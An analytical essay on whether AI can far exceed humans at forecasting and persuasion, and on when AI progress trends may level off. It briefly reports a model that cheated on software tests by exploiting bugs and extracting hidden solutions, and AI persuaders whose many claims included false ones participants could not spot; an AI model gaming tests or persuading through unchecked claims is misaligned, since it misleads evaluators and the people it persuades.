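Chess and Go involve no luck, so they may be a poor guide to work that does. A scandal in the last week of a campaign can decide an election, and a voter can ignore a good argument because she is tired. If chance accounts for most of the difference between good and bad results, the best people may already do about as well as any machine could.

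In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" on which AI can leave people as far behind as it has in chess. People lose at chess because they are slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor think speed doesn't matter in most other areas. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow tool for the fast part while people control the rest. Many other tasks have a high *irreducible error*, which nobody can avoid because the events are partly random. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that human performance on these tasks is "essentially near that limit".

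In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limits on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. A faster machine helps most with computational limits, and he argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

The essay makes two concrete predictions. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The essay makes this prediction most confidently for humans who work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second makes the same claim about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The essay stresses self-interest because participants in earlier tests of AI persuasion had little or nothing to lose. In one test, the AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity,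 which people often do anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions are imprecise because they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. They also argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. By that standard, the ceiling could hardly be above human level, since any better AI would also improve the abilities of the people using it. The forecasting prediction is easier to test because it mentions only simple tools.

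### What a forecaster can still gain

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

For an event with a true chance $p$ and a forecast $f$, the expected score is

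$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

The first part is the irreducible error, and skill can reduce only the second. If every event has a true chance of either 10% or 90%, then $p(1-p)$ is always 0.09, and no forecaster can expect an average score below 0.09. Someone who averages 0.12 can therefore improve by at most 0.03.

That 0.03 is an average of squared errors, so this forecaster typically misses the true chance by about 17 percentage points, for example by saying 73% when she should say 90%. We can't see these errors in the scores, because we never observe the true chances. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be far from the floor. If half of the events have a 10% chance and half have a 90% chance, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25.

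The floor also depends on what the forecaster knows. When a coin has landed under someone's hand, the best possible Brier score for heads is 0.25 for people who haven't seen it and zero for someone who peeks. Most events are less clear-cut, but knowing more lowers the floor for them too. Suppose that three quarters of the "90%" events are certain and the rest have a 60% chance, and that careful research can tell the two groups apart. The average chance is still 90%, but the floor for someone who has done the research is a quarter of $0.6 \times 0.4$, or 0.06. If the "10%" events split the same way, the forecaster at 0.12 has twice as much room to improve as she thought.

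AI systems can do a lot of this research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes a forecasting agent built by Preseen, a company the author works with. For one question, the agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. The author estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. A person could have found the same documents, but probably wouldn't have spent the time on one question among fifty. Speed can therefore matter in forecasting, because it changes how much information a forecaster has by the deadline.

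Forecasters can also differ in how much they infer from the same documents. A plateau in human scores might therefore reflect the lowest achievable error, or only the most that people have managed to infer.

### An earlier limit that moved

People have been too pessimistic about political forecasting before. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying experts' long-term political forecasts and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. Tetlock then helped run a forecasting contest, the Good Judgment Project, in which the best participants beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. These *superforecasters* predicted events 300 days away better than the other participants predicted events 100 days away.

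In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a review of research on expertise written in 2016 and published in 2017, Kaj Sotala reports that superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the others. He uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so these scores are about 0.125 and 0.185 on the scale used above. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.035 on the scale used above, though easier questions could explain some of the drop.

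Sotala was responding to people such as Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, who argued that uncertainty fundamentally limits intelligence. Small errors in a model grow as its predictions extend further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but points out that this doesn't mean humans are near them. He concludes that, in practice, the limits of prediction don't seem to set much of an upper bound on what AI could do.

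His evidence supports only the weaker claim that ordinary experts were well short of the floor on questions about the next year or so, since other people did better. It doesn't show how far the superforecasters were from the floor. The contest also left Kahneman and Klein's claim about long-term forecasts largely untested, because its questions were about events months away rather than decades away.

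Sotala's material on feedback may be more useful for setting a prior. He cites a list of professions in which experienced people perform poorly, including parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Many of them seldom learn whether a judgement was right. We can't tell from their track record alone whether their field is unpredictable or whether someone with enough practice could predict it.

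Machines can get some of the missing practice. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI companies give their systems snapshots of past data, have them forecast events that have already happened, then wipe their memory and try again with different instructions. This is a good way to improve a system, but using it to measure forecasting skill is risky. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum article, warns that information about the outcomes often leaks into such tests, and argues against trusting claims of superhuman forecasting based on them.

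### Machines against the best forecasters

The better comparisons use questions whose answers nobody yet knows. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on such questions, some generated automatically from data series such as share prices and others taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no system had done before.

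The institute tested the assumption that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The $p$-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high $p$-value means only that the data are consistent with equal accuracy, and noisy data are often consistent with a real difference too. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

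Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison on these grounds and others. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had found that teams outperform individuals. Many of the "market" questions were about topics such as sports statistics. ForecastBench also shows some systems the current market price, which they can copy. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

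Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone on ForecastBench could beat those prices. By 11 August, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price, and none had done reliably better once he allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. The prices may be near the lowest achievable error, or a small advantage over them may be too hard to detect. Either way, matching the superforecasters on these questions takes little more than copying a good price.

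Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a test closer to the terms of the 2025 prediction. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, just after the essay came out, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 that summer.

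The $p$-value for the summer gap was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points. The result therefore fits a lead of up to about 6 points for either humans or bots. The old gap of 20 points has clearly gone, but this test can't show who is ahead. The top four places on the individual leaderboard still went to Pros.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, one of the site's seasonal tournaments, for the first time. Hindustan Times reported that other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. In the spring, humans had taken the top two places. While the summer Cup was under way, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning it. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so the winner of such a large field has usually been lucky as well as skilled.

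None of these results falsifies the forecasting prediction. ForecastBench used an old human baseline without teamwork, the Cup ranked individual entrants, and the comparison with a human team ended in a tie. All three also cover many subjects besides geopolitics. The results don't confirm the prediction either, because machines that were going to surpass people would also have to match them first.

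### Persuasion at machine speed

The evidence is much clearer on who is ahead in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

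The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion beyond the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
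| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

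The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

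Narayanan and Kapoor argued that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in few areas, but here speed seems to account for all of the advantage. The tie at human speed still fits their view that people are close to the limit, if the limit is on what anyone can do with fifty words every ninety seconds.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

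In these experiments AI beat trained humans at persuasion, but the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's interests. The essay had already raised this objection to a test with £20 at stake. For a proper test, researchers would have to persuade volunteers to harm themselves, so they may never run one. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* counts the forecasting and persuasion predictions as already falsified or about to be, which goes further than this evidence allows.

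Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have replied publicly to the 2026 results. In a later guide to the essay, published on their site AI as Normal Technology, they emphasise that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. That argument could hold even if both predictions are wrong, because an AI that argues better than any debater can still only persuade people who read its messages.

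### Better than people, or far better?

A consistent winner may be only slightly better than the loser. In the Brier example, where the floor is 0.09, suppose a machine scores 0.093 and a human scores 0.12. The machine has removed nine tenths of the human's avoidable error, but its total score is less than a quarter lower. A list of multiples of human level could therefore include this machine as 10, based on avoidable error, or as 1.3, based on total score.

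Money gives a different picture again. If a bettor can find events that have a 55% chance and that a market prices at 50%, her Brier score on them is better than the market's by only 0.0025. But if she stakes a tenth of her money on each of 1,000 such bets, one after another, she will typically end up with about 150 times what she started with. So reports of AI systems making fortunes on prediction markets are compatible with a ceiling that is barely above the best humans in accuracy. (In practice the supply of mispriced bets runs out.)

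The persuasion results have the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the ratio of the two effects rose from 1.8 to nearly 5. That ratio means very little, because the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations disappeared for both.

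In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander tries to estimate how much better than people AI forecasters could become. He uses a rough scale on which the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then bases his estimate on the size of the gap in three other advances.

| Gap borrowed from | Highest AI score | Average AI forecast for an event that will happen, when a strong market says 50% |
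|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| Ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, an exceptional team | 65 | 56% |
| Best human chess players to best possible play | 85 | 62% |

Each of these reference classes has only one member, and the estimated gain over the market is three times as large with one as with the other. Using chess also assumes that forecasting has as much room for improvement beyond human level as chess does, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Alexander calls the calculations napkin maths and puts the chance that AIs will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

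Daniel Reeves, whose research supplied the lowest of these estimates, expects AI forecasters to become slightly superhuman at most. He and his colleagues had found that prediction markets were only a few per cent more accurate than simple models at predicting American football games and box office takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make games unpredictable, with salary caps and drafts that keep teams evenly matched. In sport, the markets improved on a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points, whereas Metaculus Pros improve on it by 0.13. The Pros therefore have a Brier score of about 0.12, but nobody knows whether the lowest achievable score on their questions is 0.11 or 0.03.

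Reeves also denies that we can infer much about other skills from forecasting. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's game that involves no skill. Nobody would conclude that machines are limited in general because they can't beat people at it. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, but not at forecasting. If he is right, a plateau in forecasting would be weak evidence about medicine or management, even though Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting to illustrate a much wider claim.

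### Updating a prior for noisy work

For someone whose prior comes from noisy real-world tasks, the forecasting results mainly make it hard to believe that the upper limit for machines is well below the level of the best humans on short-range questions like these. They barely help distinguish a limit slightly above that level from one far above it, because a tie in 2026 was about as likely in either case.

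The persuasion results should move her further. Say she starts with even odds on whether people are close to the limit at persuading strangers by text, and thinks the AI's lead was three times as likely if they aren't. Her probability that they aren't close rises from 50% to 75%. She should update less for other noisy tasks, because writing quickly doesn't help much with reading a scan or choosing whom to hire. If she uses the square root of three for those tasks, her probability rises only to 63%. These numbers are made up, but an update of about that size seems reasonable. It is far too small to justify assuming the gap is as large as in chess.

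Her estimate of the ceiling should change less. In the text experiments the AI shifted opinions about 1.4 times as much as the coached debaters, so for that task she can discard ceilings below about 1.4 times the best human effect. The rating scale also limits what anyone could achieve, because a person who starts at 50 can't move more than 50 points, about six times the uncoached debaters' average.

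Forecasting should soon provide better evidence. Alexander estimates that AI systems were gaining 0.9 points a month on his scale in mid-2026, when the best were about 5 points behind the Pros. Another year at that rate would add about 11 points and give them a clear lead. If AI systems and the Pros are still tied at the end of 2028, a ceiling near human level will look much more likely, at least for questions of this kind.

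## Estimating when AI progress will level off

If AI systems keep improving as fast as they did in mid-2026, they will overtake the best human forecasters within a year or two. Most predictions about AI depend on a similar assumption. A common objection is that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, or *sigmoid*, which looks exponential at first and then flattens out.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off but points out that this doesn't tell us when. People who understand what drives a trend can sometimes work that out. An epidemic, for example, slows as it runs out of people to infect. For someone who doesn't understand the process, Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's rule, which predicts that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Most people date the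 current era of AI progress from about 2019, so he expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

### Where the 22% comes from

Suppose that a trend lasts $T$ years in total and that we come across it when it is $t$ years old. Lindy's rule follows from two assumptions. One is that the prior density of $T$ is proportional to $1/T$, the log-uniform shape. The other is that we have arrived at a random moment in the trend's life, so its age is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $T$. The chance of finding any particular age is then also proportional to $1/T$. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to $1/T^2$ for all $T$ above $t$, and the chance that the trend lasts at least $s$ more years is

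$$\int_{t+s}^{\infty} \frac{t}{T^2}\,dT = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending sooner. The 22% matches Alexander's figure. The chance of survival falls to one half when $s$ equals $t$, so the median remaining life is seven years. The central 90% range is about 0.4 to 133 years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993 with a simpler argument. If we arrive at a random moment, there is a 50% chance that we are in the first half of the trend's life, with more of it ahead than behind. Gott said the idea came to him at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. (A single success at even odds is not much evidence.)

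Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect a long wait at the first and a short one at the second. The formula gives the second geyser a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting within the hour.

### The mean is infinite

Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", and elsewhere calls the same figure a median. It is correct only as a median, because $T$ has a Pareto distribution and, as with Hutter's rewritten scale of intelligence, the mean is infinite unless the forecaster sets a cutoff. The mean remaining life is about 28 years if she rules out trends that last more than 1,000 years in total, and about 76 years if she rules out only those that last more than a million. The median stays close to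 seven years in both cases.

More observations would solve this problem, as they did for Allied statisticians in the Second World War, who used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was making. If the tanks are numbered from 1 to $N$, and the highest of $n$ captured numbers is $m$, then $N$ is at least $m$ and probably not far above it when $n$ is large. The statisticians estimated that Germany made 327 tanks in August 1942. Conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550, and German records later showed 342.

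Lindy's rule is the German tank problem with one captured tank. With a prior proportional to $1/N$, and treating $N$ as continuous, the density after $n$ observations is

$$\frac{n\,m^n}{N^{n+1}} \quad \text{for } N > m.$$

Its median is $2^{1/n}m$, and its mean is $\frac{n}{n-1}m$, which is finite only if $n$ is above 1.

| Tanks captured | Median of $N$ | Mean of $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2m$ | infinite |
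| 2 | $1.41m$ | $2m$ |
| 10 | $1.07m$ | $1.11m$ |

A forecaster can't get a separate observation of the AI trend by waiting a year, because the trend's age will just be this year's age plus one. Statisticians estimating German tank production could treat each captured tank as a separate draw from the same production run. Other trends would supply separate observations, but each has its own total duration, and the forecaster would have to decide which trends resemble AI.

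### Is this a random moment?

In 2000, the physicist Carlton Caves showed that Gott's argument amounts to assuming the $1/T$ prior, so it suits only someone with no idea how long such things usually last. To illustrate his objection, he offered to bet Gott that some elderly dogs would not live to twice their current ages. Gott's formula gives a 12-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24, which anyone who knows dogs would consider far too high.

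Caves's objection doesn't apply to someone who knows nothing, which is the case Alexander has in mind. But most people know something about AI, such as roughly what data centres cost and how fast companies are building them. Alexander agrees that this kind of knowledge should come first.

The assumption that we are observing at a random moment can also fail. Gott warned against using his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. With trends, the bias probably runs the other way, because people notice them only after they have lasted for some time.

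A widely cited chart of AI progress comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR gives the systems software tasks and times how long skilled people take to do the same ones. A system's *task length*, which METR calls its 50% time horizon, is how long those people take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the subject, found that task lengths had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

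METR published this trend when it was already six years old, and nobody could have charted it convincingly after six months. Suppose people can ask how long a trend will last only once it is six years old, and we are asking at a random moment after that. The same calculation then gives a seven-year-old trend a median of 2.6 more years instead of seven, and a 44% chance of ending within two years instead of 22%. Six years is probably too strict a threshold, since people were discussing AI trends well before 2025, but any threshold shortens the estimate.

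### When did the trend begin?

The rule also needs a starting date. Here are some candidates, with ages as of May 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years, and median remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956: the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 3% |
| 2012: neural networks win a major image recognition contest | 14 | 13% |
| 2019: GPT-2, an early language model | 7 | 22% |
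| 2023: task lengths start to double faster | 3 | 40% |
| September 2024: the first reasoning model | 1.7 | 54% |

The last row refers to o1-preview, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained to work through problems step by step before answering.

Alexander's own wording supports measuring the trend's age from a late date. He says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last did. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's figures, in which task lengths doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) but every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). If the acceleration is real, the last change of shape was about three years before Alexander wrote, and his rule gives a 40% chance of another within two years.

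The rule also covers trends that speed up, so the next change could be another acceleration. One may already have happened. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

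### Who has the burden of proof?

Alexander uses Lindy's rule to shift the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level must either produce a model of what drives progress or explain why they don't use the rule. But the rule also implies a 50% chance that the trend ends within seven years. If the worrying level is ten years away at the current rate, the chance that the trend lasts long enough is 7/17, or 41%. So a sceptic who thinks AI probably won't reach that level on the present trend can cite Lindy's rule in support.

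In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey complains that forecasters on both sides argue about the shapes of curves without saying in advance what would prove them wrong. His example of a better approach is the physicist Didier Sornette's model of financial bubbles, in which a price rises faster than exponentially towards a critical date, with wobbles that come increasingly close together. A forecaster who fitted it to METR's data might have to commit to a change of regime between 2028 and 2030, and would be wrong if 2030 passed without one. The model would fail earlier if the wobbles never appeared. Runchey doesn't fit it himself, because METR's series is too short for a model with seven parameters.

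He says METR's trend lacks any such test, which seems too harsh. A doubling every seven months implies a figure for every future date, and several models in a row well below the implied figures would be strong evidence against the trend. The criticism applies more to Lindy's rule, since its 90% range for AI runs from a few months to more than a century. The rule can be tested only on a large collection of trends, by checking whether about half of them go on to double their age.

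### From years to a level

Even if we knew when the trend would end, we wouldn't know the upper limit of machine ability. We could try applying the same reasoning directly to ability. Suppose machines have reached level $L$ on some scale, and $L$ is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and an unknown limit $M$. With a prior for $M$ proportional to $1/M$, the median limit is $2L$. But if we instead assume that $L^2$ is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $M^2$, the median of $M^2$ is $2L^2$, and the median limit is only $1.41L$.

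The two answers differ because "a random point on the way to the limit" means different things for $M$ and $M^2$. The prior doesn't cause the difference, since it has the same shape on both scales. For durations, we have some reason to prefer an even spread over years, because someone who arrives at a random time is as likely to arrive in one year as in another. We have no similar reason to think that machines are equally likely to be at each level of ability.

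The alternative is to apply the rule to time and convert the result using the growth rate. Seven more years of doubling every 196 days would multiply task lengths by about 8,500, while doubling every 131 days would multiply them by about 750,000. So the idea that we are probably about halfway can give a median limit of 1.41, 2, 8,500 or 750,000 times the present level.

The two largest figures aren't really limits, either, because a trend can end without progress stopping. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in task lengths and additional computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing tomorrow and algorithms kept improving as before, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 285. The trend would be over, but task lengths would still grow about 500-fold in the next seven years.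 (Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers need computers to test them.)

### Fitting an S-curve

Instead of guessing, a forecaster could look for early signs of slowing in the data. The simplest S-curve is the *logistic* curve, which describes a quantity $L$ that grows at a rate $r$ towards a ceiling $K$:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = rL\left(1 - \frac{L}{K}\right).$$

The expression in brackets slows growth as $L$ rises toward the ceiling, $K$. When $L$ is 1% of $K$, growth is only 1% slower than exponential growth, and when $L$ is 50% of $K$, growth is half as fast as exponential growth. Early data therefore contain very little information about $K$.

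Two logistic curves can both start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate even if one has a ceiling of 100 and the other has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Exponential curve | Logistic curve, ceiling 100 | Logistic curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 24 | 31 |
| 128 | 56 | 114 |

After three doublings of the exponential curve, the two logistic curves differ by only 6%, although one ceiling is ten times the other. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect a gap this small. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task length at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

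In *Sigmoids Behaving Badly* (2021), Anders Sandberg and colleagues found that sigmoids often fit past data very well but forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the *inflection point*, where growth starts to slow. By then, the slowdown is already visible on a chart. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is available.

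A forecaster can do better if she knows the ceiling from another source, but for AI the ceiling is unknown. In an epidemic, by contrast, a city of a million people can't have more than a million first infections, so an epidemiologist can fix an upper bound on $K$ in advance and use the data to estimate the rest.

### The Wharton fit

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's task lengths for the 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

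A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a task length of about 110 minutes, so the fit implies a ceiling between three and four hours. Newer models had already passed that when METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart at about 6 hours, five days before the date on the preprint. Claude Opus 4.6 followed later in February at 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview in May at 16 hours or more. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had moved to a larger set of tasks, on which GPT-5 scored about 3 hours instead of 2 hours 17 minutes, but a change of that size is far too small to bring the newer results under the ceiling.

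The fit looked good partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised squared errors in minutes, and their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This method gives nearly all the weight to the longest task lengths. GPT-2 could manage only tasks that take people a few seconds, so a curve could overstate its task length tenfold without visibly changing the total error. METR fits the logarithm of task length, so a tenfold error counts equally for short and long tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two approaches aren't fairly comparable, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

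Alexander awards this paper first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", but Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. Their second, more interesting model treats a system's ability as the product of two parts. They found that progress in the first part, the underlying language model, passed its inflection point in November 2024, and that the second part, reasoning, has an inflection point in June 2026. When one part levels off, the other can keep the product growing almost exponentially for a while. They prove that a product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points flattens only after the last one. On this view, exponential progress continues as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, and we can't tell from the data whether they will.

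The early 2026 results didn't refute this second model, because its predictions stayed close to METR's trend until about July. Extending GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes at one doubling every seven months gives about 7 hours by July 2026. A sigmoid at its inflection point has only one doubling left, which suggests a ceiling of roughly 14 hours. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's update of November 2026 put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with task lengths doubling every 3.6 months. If those figures are right, the second model's plateau hasn't appeared either. Defenders of the model could reply that another breakthrough must have arrived. That would be consistent with the model, but the model would then no longer predict when progress will stop.

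### What task lengths can and can't show

METR fits a simple formula to each system's results. If $t$ is the time a task takes a person and $h$ is the system's task length, the chance that the system succeeds is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate $h$ well, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, some that the system can do and some that it can't. By mid-2026 it was running out of hard ones. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 that January and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five were as long as 16 hours. METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable.

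Choices in the analysis therefore matter more for the newest systems, which are the ones that would show a plateau. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, which cut recent task lengths by up to 20% but barely changed the older ones. The effect is larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. Its task length is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, so a forecaster could find a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration in that single model.

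Measuring progress by the length of task an AI can complete is also a problem, because equal increases in length are not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used which systems had solved each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress could appear to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes, and its return to the normal rate could then look like the start of a plateau.

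Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also gave each system an ability score, estimated partly from how long tasks take humans but not measured in units of time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's chart, which shows task length on a logarithmic axis. So the same progress is roughly a straight line in ability and an exponential in task length. Someone who expects exponentials to level off may not expect the same of a straight line, even though both describe the same systems.

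Human time also can't serve as a unit forever. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from a week's work to the 80,000 hours of a human career in a little over three years. No one could then time a person on the tasks needed to measure further progress. If METR's chart stopped there, the lack of a human comparison would be the reason, and machines could still be improving.

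AI capabilities also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that task lengths for mathematics were similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of these tasks, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress in this kind of judgement could level off while software scores were still doubling.

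The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work already shows a different trend. He relies mainly on OpenAI's data on how often its AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026).

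Fitting METR's formula to these two pairs of numbers gives a task length of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This very rough calculation supports half of Naam's case. The October figure is nearly twenty times lower than the working week estimated from METR's tests, but task length doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. Naam bases his claim of much slower growth on the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and progress could well be slower at that standard. Neither measure had levelled off by October.

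### Limits that failed and limits that held

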